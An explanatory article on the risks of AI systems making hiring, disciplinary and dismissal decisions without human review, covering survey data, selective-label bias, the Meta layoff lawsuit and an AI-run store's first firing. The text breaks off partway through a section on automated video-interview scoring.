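# AI that hires, disciplines or fires people without human review: the risks, and the decisions that need a person

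## What is a personnel decision without human review, and how common is it?

A personnel decision is a decision about a person's work: whether to hire them, what to pay them, which shifts and tasks to assign them, how to rate their work, and whether to promote, discipline, lay off or dismiss them. Many employers now make these decisions with the help of automated decision systems, which are software that produces scores, classifications, recommendations or decisions to assist or replace human judgment. A decision is fully autonomous if no person examines the case before the decision takes effect. Human review means that a person who can change the outcome examines the individual case, before or after the outcome takes effect.

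Much of the research on these decisions uses the broader term "algorithmic management". Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces*, a study by the EU agency for living and working conditions, defines it as the use of digital technologies to fully or partly automate managerial functions. This definition covers both a rota program with no AI and software that closes a courier's account overnight.

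### One worker, from application to dismissal

Suppose a woman applies for a job in an insurer's call centre. Software may have affected her chances before she applied, because an advertising platform selected who saw the vacancy. A parser extracts her qualifications and past jobs from her résumé and sorts them into fields. A screening question can end her application immediately, for instance if she says she cannot work Saturdays. If she passes, one program ranks her against the other applicants, another scores her online test or recorded interview, and a calendar tool books the meeting with a recruiter.

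Even clerical uses of AI can affect whether an applicant is considered for a job. *The State of AI in HR 2026*, based on a December 2025 survey of 1,908 HR professionals by SHRM, their American association, found that most real uses were routine, such as parsing résumés, scheduling interviews and programming job ads. But if a parser misreads a date and records a five-year gap in an applicant's career, that error carries into her ranking, which may determine whether anyone reads her application.

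Once she has the job, her employer uses different software to manage her. According to a November 2026 commentary in Social Europe, an online magazine on European policy, algorithms increasingly allocate tasks, set shifts, assess performance, influence pay and recommend disciplinary measures. In the call centre, a program could route calls to her, set her hours from a forecast of demand, log the length of each call and turn the log into a monthly rating that affects her bonus. Several low ratings in a row produce a warning, and when the insurer cuts staff, a program ranks her team and puts her near the bottom. A manager who looks at that list sees one number, based on many earlier outputs that the manager never saw.

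If she delivered meals for an app instead, the equivalent of being fired would be deactivation, in which the platform closes or suspends her account and her work stops immediately.

### Four degrees of automation

People say "the software decided" about quite different arrangements. Suppose the woman has arrived late six times in two months.

1. **The software informs.** Her supervisor opens an attendance report, sees the six late arrivals and works out what to do.
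2. **The software recommends and a person decides.** The program proposes a written warning, and nothing happens until the supervisor approves it.
3. **The software decides and a person may veto or hear an appeal.** The warning goes out on Friday unless the supervisor stops it, or it goes out immediately and she can contest it.
4. **The software decides alone.** The warning goes into her file, and nobody has the job of looking at it.

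A useful test for human review is what happens when the supervisor does nothing. If the software only recommends a warning, the worker does not receive one unless the supervisor acts. If the supervisor can only veto the warning, it is issued by default, and the software alone makes the decision in every case the supervisor does not open. An appeal comes after the warning has been issued, and depends on the worker knowing there is a decision to appeal.

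Most algorithmic management in Europe assists or augments human managers rather than fully automating their decisions, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). This describes the tools' intended purpose, but in practice a recommendation can become the decision without anyone choosing to let it.

Rejecting applicants by a cut-off score is the clearest example of a personnel decision without human review. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications, and a tool scores each one out of 100. The vendor calls the score a recommendation. The recruiter has time for about 50 applications, so she displays only those scoring above 80, reads those 50 carefully, and invites ten people to an interview. The other 950 are rejected because they scored below a threshold that she may have chosen to fit her schedule. A person took part in the process, but nobody examined 95 per cent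 of the applicants. A ranked list without a threshold has the same effect if the recruiter starts at the top and stops once she has enough good candidates.

*Recruitment rewired*, by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), concludes that many employers with automated recruitment are likely relying on "solely automated decisions", a legal category whose test is explained later. Most had not realised this and thought of their tools as decision support, according to DLA Piper's summary, *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). In *Algorithms in the hiring room*, the law firm Browne Jacobson suspects that many employers felt safe because a recruiter or HR manager reviews a shortlist. But the employers used automation most in the early filtering of candidates, according to National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use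 of automated hiring tools*, and candidates removed by a filter never reach a shortlist. The evidence comes from just over 30 employers who talked to the regulator voluntarily, as SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) notes, so it shows how employers come to rely on automated decisions without realising it, but not what share of them do.

Even when a person sees every case, the review can be cursory. A manager who approves 200 recommendations in an hour spends an average of 18 seconds on each.

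### Four kinds of system

Fixed rules are the oldest way to make personnel decisions without human review. A person writes down a condition and a consequence, such as a warning after three late arrivals in thirty days. Someone whose train broke down three times would still get the warning, but anyone can read the rule and see why.

To build a predictive score, a developer gives a program the records of earlier applicants or employees, along with an outcome such as whether each stayed a year. The program calculates which features were associated with that outcome and uses them to score each new person. When the program uses many features, even the developer may struggle to explain why one applicant scored 71 and another 64.

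A recruiter can give a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, a job description, an application and an instruction to rate the candidate and give reasons, and the model generates a written answer. It generates the reasons in the same way as the rating, so the reasons, though often well written, do not prove how the rating came about. A small change in the instruction can also change the rating. A manager can do this without an HR department or special software. Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025) reports that a little over half of the surveyed managers who used AI in personnel matters used ChatGPT.

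An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as email, calendars and payments. If told to deal with attendance problems, it could look up the records, ask a worker for an explanation, assess the reply, issue a warning and book a disciplinary meeting. A person or another program has to act on a score or rating before it has any effect, whereas an agent can take every step itself, and several decisions may have taken effect by the time anyone reads the log.

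The kind of system does not determine how automated a decision is. The Saturday question is a crude rule, but it rejects people without human review. A language model that only summarises a personnel file leaves the decision to the person who reads the summary.

### What makes a decision consequential

The marks of a consequential decision are loss of income, a lasting record and difficulty of reversal. Software that gives the call-centre worker the wrong lunch break inconveniences her for an hour, but if it gets her dismissed, her income stops and future employers will ask why she left. The insurer may reinstate her after four months, but by then she has missed four months' rent and her team has reorganised around her absence.

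A decision's label is a poor guide to how seriously it affects someone. A scheduling program that gives a worker four hours less each week, at 15 euros an hour, costs her 3,120 euros over a year, though no single week's rota would look worth a complaint. Rejection at the application stage is harder to classify, because the applicant loses an income she never had. She usually cannot get the decision reversed, since the vacancy fills and she rarely learns the reason.

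### Validity, errors and base rates

Validity is how well an assessment measures what it claims to measure. In hiring, researchers often express it as the correlation between people's scores and their later job performance, where 0 means no relation and 1 means scores predict performance perfectly. Correlations are easy to overrate. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.3, about 60 of every 100 people in the top half of scores will also be in the top half of performance, compared with 50 by chance. At a correlation of 0.5, the figure is about 67.

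An assessment of this sort makes two kinds of error. A false positive is a case the system wrongly flags, and a false negative is a case it should have flagged but missed. Which error hurts the worker depends on what the system looks for. When it looks for misconduct, a false positive can mark an innocent employee for dismissal, whereas when it looks for promising applicants, a false negative means it has overlooked a good candidate.

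The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common the misconduct is. Suppose a firm has 10,000 employees, of whom 100 falsify their hours, and a detection system catches 90 per cent of the cheats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest staff. It flags 90 cheats and 495 honest employees, so 85 per cent of the 585 people on the list did nothing wrong. If 2,000 of the employees were cheats, the same system would flag 1,800 cheats and 400 honest people, and the share of wrong flags would fall to 18 per cent. An employer can therefore tell little about a particular list of names from a vendor's accuracy figure without also knowing roughly how common the misconduct is. Serious misconduct is presumably rare in most workplaces, which makes a high share of wrong flags more likely.

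Somebody could go through the 585 names and clear the innocent, but they might not because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

### How many employers do this?

The surveys mostly measure whether firms or managers use such software, which is a much larger thing than decisions without a person.

The latest European figures come from a Flash Eurobarometer, a short survey that the European Commission published in October 2026. It covered small and medium-sized firms and mid-caps, the next size up. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* reports that 42 per cent of these firms use AI or algorithmic management and a further 21 per cent plan to. Most users called their use limited and experimental. Much of it has nothing to do with personnel, and the most common application was customer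 service, at 47 per cent of users. About 36 per cent of users monitor performance and productivity with these tools, or about 15 per cent of all firms surveyed.

In the same survey, 90 per cent of companies said that people make the decisions, and 2 per cent use fully automated systems, according to Calea Europeană's *Eurobarometru*, a Romanian news report. The Brussels Times gives the 2 per cent as a share of decisions, which would be a different measure, since one firm with an automated rota can account for thousands of decisions a week. The figure is small either way. Forty-nine per cent of the companies said they do not trust such systems for decisions about staff.

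Older European surveys seem to conflict on how common algorithmic management is. The European Parliamentary Research Service cites one survey from 2024 in which 14.5 per cent of firms use it, and another from the same year in which 42.3 per cent of workers are subject to it, ranging from 27 per cent in Greece to 70 per cent in Denmark. An earlier Eurobarometer gives 51.3 per cent. Part of the gap arises because a survey of firms gives a bakery with five staff the same weight as a carmaker, while a survey of workers weights each by its number of staff. The surveys also word their questions differently. The 42 per cent figure for workers in 2024 matches the one for smaller firms in 2026 only by coincidence.

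The OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies, surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, according to TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025). In France, 40 per cent of managers said that their firms had software to evaluate workers' performance, compared with 27 per cent in Italy and 11 per cent in Japan.

In the United States, 39 per cent of the HR professionals in SHRM's survey had AI in their HR function, rising to 60 per cent in the largest organisations, and 27 per cent had it in recruiting. Labour and employee relations, which normally handles discipline and grievances, was among the areas with the least AI. In June 2025 the résumé site Resume Builder surveyed 1,342 American managers. Axios reports that 65 per cent used AI at work and that 94 per cent of those used it for decisions about the people under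 them. *Half of managers use AI to determine who gets promoted and fired*, Resume Builder's own report, found that among managers who used AI to manage their teams, 5 per cent let it decide without human input all the time, 16 per cent often and 24 per cent sometimes. Roughly 13 per cent of all the managers surveyed therefore let AI decide without human input often or all the time. The difference between the two surveys may well come from chatbots that managers use on their own, unseen by HR departments.

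*3 in 5 managers use AI to decide who gets laid off* (2026), a newer survey from another résumé site, ResumeTemplates.com, covers 1,000 American managers at companies with more than 500 employees. It included only managers who already used AI for decisions about their staff. Of these, 59 per cent use it to help decide layoffs, and 43 per cent have at least occasionally let it make a layoff decision with no human review, including 17 per cent who do so often or all the time. Others who repeat these numbers tend to leave out that the survey was limited to managers who already used AI. For example, Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* said that one in four managers often use AI to help decide whom to cut, as though the survey had asked managers in general.

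The two surveys do not establish a trend, because one asked about all kinds of decisions and the other asked people at larger firms about layoffs. Both relied on self-reports from an online questionnaire.

It is also unclear what respondents meant by letting AI decide. If the 43 per cent refers to all 1,000 managers, as the write-up implies, nearly three quarters of those who use AI for layoffs have let it make the choice at least once, which seems high for a step that usually passes through HR. Perhaps many were thinking of a time they asked a chatbot for a name and passed it on. People typed the question and told the worker, but nobody examined her case, so the decision was still fully autonomous. ResumeTemplates.com also found that 91 per cent would override a recommendation they disagreed with, but this offers limited reassurance because a manager has to look at the case to disagree.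 Among managers very confident in the AI's layoff decisions, 80 per cent let it run unsupervised at least occasionally, compared with 3 per cent of those with no confidence in it.

The Eurobarometer's 2 per cent and the layoff survey's 43 per cent can therefore both come from honest answers. In the first, companies described their systems. In the second, managers who were picked because they use AI on their staff described their own habits. The lower figure deserves more suspicion than it gets, because the employer with 950 unread applications would tick "people decide" in good faith, as most of the employers who spoke to the ICO probably would have. A better count would have to come from the systems' logs, which can record whether anyone opened a person's file before the rejection or dismissal went out.

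## Why can bad decisions go unnoticed when nobody checks them?

A system's log can record whether anyone opened a person's file, but not whether the decision was right. Employers usually learn that from what happens afterwards. A supervisor notices within weeks if a new hire cannot do the job, but when an employer rejects someone who would have done it well, that person goes to work elsewhere and the employer's records look the same as if the rejection had been correct.

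### Outcomes exist only for the people selected

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome that developers use to train or test a program, such as whether an employee stayed a year. Labels are selective if they exist only for people an earlier decision let through. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) use bail as an example in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A court can find out whether a defendant would come back for his hearing only if the judge releases him.

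According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the problem is widespread outside criminal justice, particularly where earlier decisions screen people in or out. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives the example of child welfare, where agencies observe some outcomes, such as a move into foster care, only for the cases they chose to investigate. Hiring has the same problem, because performance ratings exist only for people who got the job.

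Recruiters choose deliberately, sometimes using information that no database holds, so the people they hire may differ from the people they reject in ways the records don't show. If employers hired at random, the two groups would be similar, and the lack of outcomes for rejected applicants would do little harm. Suppose a recruiter phones the former bosses of two applicants with identical résumés and hires the one whose boss praised her. A program that has only the résumés will rate the other applicant just as highly, and the records can't correct it because they don't show how the rejected applicant would have performed.

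Statisticians are still working on this. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range of possible answers when the decision-maker knew things that aren't in the data. To give a single figure, it has to assume that the recorded information accounts for who was selected and that everyone had some chance of selection. A strict cut-off violates the second assumption because people below it have no chance.

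Lakkaraju and colleagues' partial solution to this problem, called contraction, relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose an HR department assigns applications to its recruiters at random. One recruiter passes 30 of every 100 applicants and a stricter colleague passes 20. Outcomes are known for all 30 of the lenient recruiter's picks, so a researcher can have the program drop the ten it rates lowest and compare the remaining 20 with the stricter recruiter's 20, without guessing how rejected applicants would have done. But if the firm replaces all its recruiters with one program and one cut-off, no lenient recruiter is left to supply the extra outcomes, so the firm also loses one of the better ways to measure the program's mistakes.

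### A worked example with 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply to an employer, and 200 of them would do the job well. The employer hires 100 people, of whom 60 do the job well. Its screening system rejects all 200 applicants with a career gap, although 40 of them would have done the job well.

| | Applicants | Hired | Suitable people hired | Suitable people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
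| No career gap | 800 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Career gap | 200 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 140 |

The employer can calculate that 60 per cent of its hires worked out, three times the 20 per cent it would expect from picking names at random, and it may well be pleased with the software. But it doesn't have the figures to work out that it hired only 60 of the 200 suitable applicants, or 30 per cent.

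Nothing in these records would prompt anyone to look for the exclusion. Even someone who checked and found that none of the 200 applicants with a career gap had been hired could not tell whether the system had wrongly rejected 40 of them or none. The employer would have recorded the same 100 hires and 60 successes if every applicant with a gap had been unsuitable.

To find out, the employer could pick 50 of the 200 at random and hire them for a three-month trial. About ten would prove suitable, though by chance the number could easily be anywhere from five to 15. A manager might compare this 20 per cent with the usual 60 per cent and conclude that the system was right.

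That comparison is unfair because it sets a random sample of one group against the best of another. If the employer opened its vacancies to people with career gaps, they would replace its lowest-scoring hires, so the fair comparison is with the applicants just above the cut-off. Suppose that 56 of the 80 highest-scoring hires are suitable, but only four of the 20 lowest-scoring. Those 20 then have a success rate of 20 per cent, the same as applicants with career gaps picked at random.

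The employer could also do better than choosing at random by scoring applicants with gaps on everything else in their files. If the score works as well for them as for the others, the best 20 of the 200 would include 14 suitable people, the same 70 per cent as among the best 80 of the other 800. Replacing its 20 weakest hires with those 20 would give the employer 70 suitable people instead of 60. It was losing ten suitable employees in each round of hiring while its success rate looked healthy.

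### Why wrongful dismissals are hard to see

When an employer dismisses a worker by mistake, nobody sees the work she would have done if she had stayed, which is the evidence that would show the mistake. *Ground(less) Truth* explains that people can observe an outcome under only one of the possible decisions. The employer may know a great deal about her work, but only up to the day she left.

Performance figures can improve after unjustified dismissals. A call centre might have 100 equally able workers whose monthly ratings vary around 70 purely by luck. If the ten lowest average 58 in March and a program dismisses them, ten equally able replacements would average about 70 in April. The manager would see a rise of about 12 points at those ten desks and might credit the software. But the dismissed workers would also have averaged about 70, because only bad luck had put them at the bottom.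 Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Real ratings reflect some skill as well as luck, so real dismissals would not all be mistakes, but part of any such improvement would have happened anyway.

The opposite error, keeping someone who should go, is easier to notice because the person still works there. An employer that corrects its system only for the errors it can see will therefore tend to make it stricter. In hiring, for example, managers complain about bad recruits, so HR raises the cut-off. A larger share of recruits then succeed, but the system also rejects more good applicants, whom the employer never meets.

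### Retraining on the system's own choices

Developers periodically retrain predictive systems on newer data. If the new data come from people the system itself selected, an early mistake can persist. A year after the employer above hires its 100 people, the developer collects their performance ratings and finds that none of them has a career gap. Both of the obvious ways to proceed go wrong.

The developer can train only on the people hired, so the program has no information about applicants with gaps and must extrapolate from everyone else. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that such extrapolation will not necessarily be correct. Testing the new version on a held-back portion of last year's hires would not show whether it is, because none of them has a gap either. The system can score very well on that test and still be wrong about a fifth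 of the applicants.

The developer can instead treat "not hired" as a bad outcome, which at least brings the rejected applicants into the data. The program then penalizes gaps heavily, based only on the system's own earlier rejections of all 200 people with gaps.

Dismissals can form the same kind of loop. Suppose a program predicts which workers will leave within a year, and the employer dismisses them because of that prediction. The database then records that they left early, so each dismissal counts as a correct prediction.

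Human choices can also start a feedback loop. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) simulated résumé screening with 88,666 real applications to a large American company. They trained a conventional model on the company's records and updated it with the results of the applicants it picked. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4 per cent of the people recruiters had interviewed, but only 4.2 per cent of those the model picked for interview. The updates did not correct this, because the model never picked applicants in order to learn more about people like them.

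### Proxy measures, and the lawsuit against Meta

Even when an employer records an outcome for everybody, it may be measuring the wrong thing. A proxy measure is something easy to record that stands in for the quality that matters, such as logged activity in place of good work. For example, a program might rate call centre workers by how quickly they finish their calls. If everyone hands the angriest customers to the most patient person on the team, she would get one of the worst ratings. Her colleagues know why her calls are long, but the log doesn't record the reason.

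More data of the same kind will not show whether an AI's decisions are biased. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* argues that, for diagnoses, observational records alone cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels, and that finding out may take a carefully planned experiment. The same should hold for performance ratings, where low scores for one group could reflect its work or the way the employer measures work.

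A lawsuit against Meta concerns proxies of this sort. In April 2026 Meta announced that it would lay off about 8,000 employees, about 10 per cent of its workforce, according to the law firm Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*. Twenty-six of those affected sued in a federal court in California on July 13, according to Carlton Fields, another law firm. Fortune (2026) reports that all 26 had taken protected leave and had requested or received a disability accommodation, and that many had been on pregnancy or parental leave.

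Workers suing Meta allege that AI systems chose whom to lay off. Their complaint denies that the list came from "the considered judgment of managers who knew the work", according to Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026). The Reuters reporter Daniel Wiessner writes that the alleged inputs include Metamate, an internal assistant built on a language model, and a "second brain" that employees trained and that tracked their messages and documents. A productivity score allegedly drew on keystrokes, screen content, emails and browser history. The workers also say that Meta scored employees on how much they used AI, and that scores fell for people on leave because Meta left these systems running.

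Leave could plausibly have this effect if the allegations are true. Suppose a firm adds up logged activity over six months, and two employees each log 1,000 actions in every month they work. One works all six months and reaches 6,000. The other is on parental leave for four months and reaches 2,000, so she ranks far below a colleague who works at the same pace. The firm could correct for this by dividing by months worked, but only if someone thought to do it. A score for AI use would be harder to correct, because someone who was away while colleagues took up a new tool would come back behind them in using it.

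All of this could have happened without anyone at Meta intending to penalise leave. But one plaintiff alleges that a manager discouraged him from taking medical leave and warned that it would get him selected for a layoff, according to Fortune. If that is true, at least one person foresaw the effect.

Carrier Management (2026) reports that Meta denies wrongdoing and says people made the layoff decisions. The workers' account and Meta's could both be partly true, since managers could have approved a list that software had ranked. The workers would then need to show how much the ranking mattered, and Meta holds most of the evidence. According to an analysis carried by Euronext, proof is the hard part of such claims.

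In July Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs with a temporary restraining order, a short emergency ban, because the workers could not show that losing their jobs was "irreparable harm" in the legal sense. The court has not yet decided whether software selected them or whether the selection was unlawful. In their description of the order, the workers' lawyers say the judge recognised that the case raises "serious questions".

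The judge did not rule out a preliminary injunction, which would last longer than the emergency order. CXM's *Judge Won't Block Meta AI Layoffs, But Leaves Door Open* reports that he expected to rule on it in August and suggested he might change his mind once he had more details. When Manatt wrote, the decision was still awaiting further argument and evidence about Meta's selection criteria. The workers' main claims go to private arbitration, where proceedings are usually confidential, so the public may never learn exactly how Meta drew up the layoff list. In *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't*, the law firm Holland & Hart says the lawsuit proves "nothing, yet", but advises employers to ask what their supposedly neutral metrics measure.

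### Luna, the AI store manager

A system that is too lenient can also go wrong for a long time before anyone notices. On 1 April 2026, Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, received 100,000 dollars, a credit card and instructions to make a profit. It advertised for staff and held about 20 interviews of five to 15 minutes each. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay.

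Luna also wrote an employee handbook. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), it set a formal written warning for three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness. But Luna lost track of the handbook, and when one worker later arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna routinely forgave it. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, but took no contractual action. The Star reports that this lasted for weeks, while The Next Web reports months.

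Eventually Andon Labs staff stepped in and told Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the worker was "really the right fit". Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance from the company, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*. Luna also advised that the worker should hear the news in a conversation with a person, Pirate Wires (2026) reports. Andon Labs staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

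On 14 August the company published its own account, "AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire". NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reproduces the social media post in which the company announced that, as far as it knew, an AI boss had fired a human employee for the first time.

People decided to fire the worker on Luna's recommendation, which is the second of the four degrees of automation. If Andon Labs had done nothing, the worker would have kept the job, as they had through 17 late shifts. People also chose the timing, directed Luna to the handbook and asked it a leading question. The company acknowledges that Luna "needed a nudge from us". It had also added "For now" to its assurance, quoted by Fortune (2026) in June, that nobody's livelihood depended on an AI's judgment alone.

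However, the human review may have been narrow. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, told Business Insider that the lab would intervene if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision, but saw no need to here because the policy was clear and the firing warranted. A reviewer who asks only whether a dismissal is permissible could approve many that a good manager would avoid. A count of late shifts also does not distinguish someone who overslept from someone caring for a sick parent. And a worker whose boss keeps forgiving lateness may reasonably believe it is tolerated.

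The case shows that an agent can write a rule, lose it and then manage people for a long time without applying it, but not how often this happens or whether AI managers are generally too lenient. Petersson thinks a human boss would have acted much sooner, which is plausible, but no human manager ran the same shop for comparison. A co-worker supported the decision, telling Pirate Wires that the colleague had been unreliable. He also described Luna as "a damn near non-entity" and the job as the easiest he had ever had.

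Andon Labs replayed the case on seven leading models and claims that most would have done the same. This makes it less likely that the recommendation was a quirk of one model, though all seven received the same worker's case. Andon Labs says Luna was using Claude Opus 4.8, while The Next Web says it was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna was also lenient in July, when it was running on a different model, Claude Fable 5. An employee who had said they would be half an hour late opened the store 91 minutes late, and Luna logged it as "no issue".

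The worst hiring mistakes at the shop, if there were any, probably went unnoticed. Luna presumably hired the worker who was late, so that mistake was noticed. But Luna also turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience, and nobody will find out whether one of them would have opened the shop on time. Bengt, an earlier Andon Labs agent, had hired a person for a task. A mistake in that kind of hiring usually wastes no more than the fee and some time, whereas a mistake about an employee can affect months of income.

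### Ways to find the hidden errors

An employer can check whether it is rejecting good applicants by selecting some it would otherwise turn down. In the simulation described above, Li and colleagues tested an algorithm that does this by adding what MIT Sloan describes as an "exploration bonus" to the scores of the candidates the firm knows least about. Suppose two applicants each have an estimated 30 per cent chance of being good enough to hire. The first resembles thousands of earlier candidates, so the plausible range is 28 to 32 per cent. The second has an unusual career, and the range is 10 to 50 per cent. The algorithm ranks people by the top of the range, so it picks the second applicant. The result narrows the range for similar people, and if they keep turning out badly, the bonus shrinks.

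In the simulation, Black and Hispanic applicants made up 24.3 per cent of those the exploring algorithm would have interviewed. An estimated 27 per cent of its picks would have been hired, compared with 32 per cent for the conventional model and 10 per cent for the company's recruiters. Exploration would therefore have led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the conventional model, though better predictions could later make up some of the difference.

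Li and colleagues had to deal with selective labels themselves when making these estimates, because the company had interviewed only about 5 per cent of applicants. They first compared scores with results among interviewed applicants. They then estimated the missing results from interviewed applicants with similar résumés. This works only if recruiters had no important information beyond the résumé, so the researchers also used the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters. People who got past strict recruiters did no better than people who got past lenient ones, which suggests that the recruiters were not using valuable information missing from the résumés. The three approaches agreed, which makes the result more credible than any one of them would alone.

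The study's main weakness is that it measures an applicant's quality by whether the company would hire them, a proxy that reflects the company's own preferences. Performance ratings and promotions were available for only a small subset of hires, where the evidence was encouraging but noisy. The study also relied on past records, and the researchers found no reports of companies using the method.

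Exploring through interviews is much cheaper than through trial hires, because an interview takes only a few hours of staff time. In the worked example, a trial of 50 people would mean three months' wages and training for about 40 who prove unsuitable, some of whom might have given up other work to come. A work-sample test, in which applicants do a short piece of the actual job, would be a reasonable compromise. For dismissals, an employer could give a random share of low-rated workers another three months and some support, then check how many recover. It would have to accept some poor work in the meantime, and it could not do this with someone accused of violence.

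A second remedy is for the employer to ask a sample of rejected applicants, a year later, what work they are doing and how it is going. This costs little, but many will not reply, and those who are doing well may be more likely to answer. Success in a job at another company is also only a rough guide to success in this one. Failure is even harder to interpret, because if other employers use the same software, an applicant may be out of work because those employers all made the same mistake.

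Appeals can also provide data on errors. Suppose a delivery platform deactivates 1,000 accounts, 100 workers appeal, and the platform reinstates 30 of them. If those reinstatements are right, at least 3 per cent of the deactivations were wrong. The 30 per cent success rate among appeals cannot be assumed to apply to all 1,000 deactivations, because workers with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. But the 900 who did not appeal may also include workers who were wrongly deactivated and had found other work or did not know they could appeal.

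The platform can close much of this gap by also reviewing a random sample of the uncontested cases. If it checks 100 of the 900 and finds ten mistakes, it can estimate about 90 mistakes among all 900. Adding the 30 found through appeals gives about 120 wrong deactivations, or 12 per cent, four times the number found through appeals alone. At half an hour per case, the check would take 50 hours, and its value depends on whether the reviewers can recognise mistakes.

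## Can software judge social skills and suitability for a job?

An employer can measure how fast an applicant types by timing her on a page of text. Two testers would get almost the same number, and typing is part of the job. A coding test is nearly as simple, because the applicant's program either works or it doesn't. But the insurer with the call centre probably cares more about whether an applicant stays calm when a customer shouts, and that is much harder to measure.

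Suitability depends on the role and the team, which makes it harder for software to judge. A quick, talkative person might do well at selling insurance policies and badly on a phone line for bereaved customers, and a team with five talkers may need someone who listens. Vendors have a commercial reason to overlook this, since they can sell one general score to every employer. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* examines scores that developers designed to apply across job roles and organisations.

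People show their social skills mainly when they deal with others. An applicant who records her answers on camera never has to cope with anyone who interrupts or misunderstands her. A live interviewer can at least push back, though a job interview is still a short, odd conversation in which the applicant is on her best behaviour.

Scores for social skills are also harder to check than a typing test, where a developer can count the errors. The developer usually compares a score for patience with a supervisor's rating, and two supervisors may disagree about the same worker because one thinks her long calls are kind and the other thinks they are slow. This noise makes any score look less accurate than it is. The observed correlation between scores and ratings equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which here means the correlation between two supervisors'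 ratings of the same people. If the supervisors' ratings correlate at 0.5, a score with a true correlation of 0.5 will show only about 0.35.

So some tools may be better than their validation studies suggest. But supervisors can also agree with each other and be wrong. If all of them underrate people with a certain regional accent, their ratings will look reliable, and a tool that underrates the same people will look accurate.

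### Stability, meaning and prediction

An employer can ask whether the same person would get the same score again, whether the score measures the trait it is named after, and whether it predicts how well people do the job. For example, a program might measure how much an applicant's pitch varies and produce a score labeled "empathy". The same recording would get the same score every time, but the score may have nothing to do with empathy. It could still predict sales if customers like lively voices. Even a perfectly accurate measure of extraversion may be useless for choosing someone to check invoices at night.

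A score must first be stable, because one that changes for no good reason can't measure or predict much. Researchers usually measure stability as the correlation between two sets of scores for the same people. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) uses a standard from an established textbook on testing. Under that standard, a correlation of 0.80 is good enough for comparing groups, but decisions about individuals need at least 0.90 and preferably 0.95.

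### What a correlation means for two candidates

A correlation is easier to judge as a bet on two people. Suppose two applicants compete for one job, and scores and later performance follow bell curves with a correlation of r (in technical terms, a bivariate normal distribution). The higher scorer then turns out to be the better performer with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where the arcsine is in radians.

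| Correlation (r) | Chance that the higher scorer is the better performer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

The formula comes from the difference between the two applicants' scores and the difference between their performances. These differences also have a correlation of r, and the higher scorer is the better performer whenever they have the same sign. After scaling, the performance difference equals r times the score difference plus √(1 − r²) times an independent random part. On a graph of the score difference against the random part, the points scatter evenly in all directions, so a probability is a share of the full circle. The points with matching signs fill two wedges, each with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r), and dividing the sum of these angles by 2π gives the formula.

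This is an average over all pairs, including those with nearly equal scores. At a correlation of 0.3, if two applicants' scores differ by a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), the higher scorer is the better performer 51 per cent of the time. If their scores differ by two standard deviations, the figure is about 67 per cent. A ranked list can hide this difference, because it shows the applicants one place apart in both cases.

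### How an automated interview assessment works

Vendors rarely publish how their products turn an interview into a score. Hickman, Bosch and colleagues built their own system for *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* (2021), so its steps are easier to follow. It scores the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability.

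The interviewee records answers on video, and speech recognition software transcribes them. Other programs then turn the interview into numbers called features. Some features describe the words, such as the length of the answer, the share of long words, and how often certain words and two-word phrases occur. Others describe the sound, including pitch, loudness and the length of silences. The rest describe the position of the head and the strength of 19 facial movements.

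To train the system, the researchers needed a label for each person in the videos, in this case a personality rating. They tried both self-ratings from a questionnaire and ratings from other people who watched the videos. A machine-learning model then learned which combinations of features went with high or low ratings. When a new person records an interview, the model applies the weights it learned to her features and produces a score.

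Something can go wrong at every step:

- **Recording.** A cheap microphone or a noisy flat changes the sound, and dim light changes what the software can detect of a face.
- **Transcript.** If the speech recognition makes more mistakes with an applicant's accent, the errors carry over into every feature based on her words. People who stammer or whose speech is slurred can have the same problem.
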